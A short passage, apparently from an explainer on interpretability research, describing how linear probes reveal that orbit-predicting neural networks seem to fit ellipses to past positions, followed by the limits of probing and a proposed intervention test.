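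When a network used only the last two positions, a linear probe could read the force from it with an $R^2$ of 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ for force fell to about 0.9, but a probe could now read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The networks that used more positions also predicted better. They seem to have fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued it, as Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton. That model is coherent for these orbits, but it would fail if a second large planet pulled on the first.

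Probing only for force would have missed the ellipse, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. They trained different networks, so their results don't show that the 2025 network also used ellipses. They also didn't test whether the new networks use what the probes found. One could test this by altering the ellipse in the activations and checking whether the predicted orbit changes to match.
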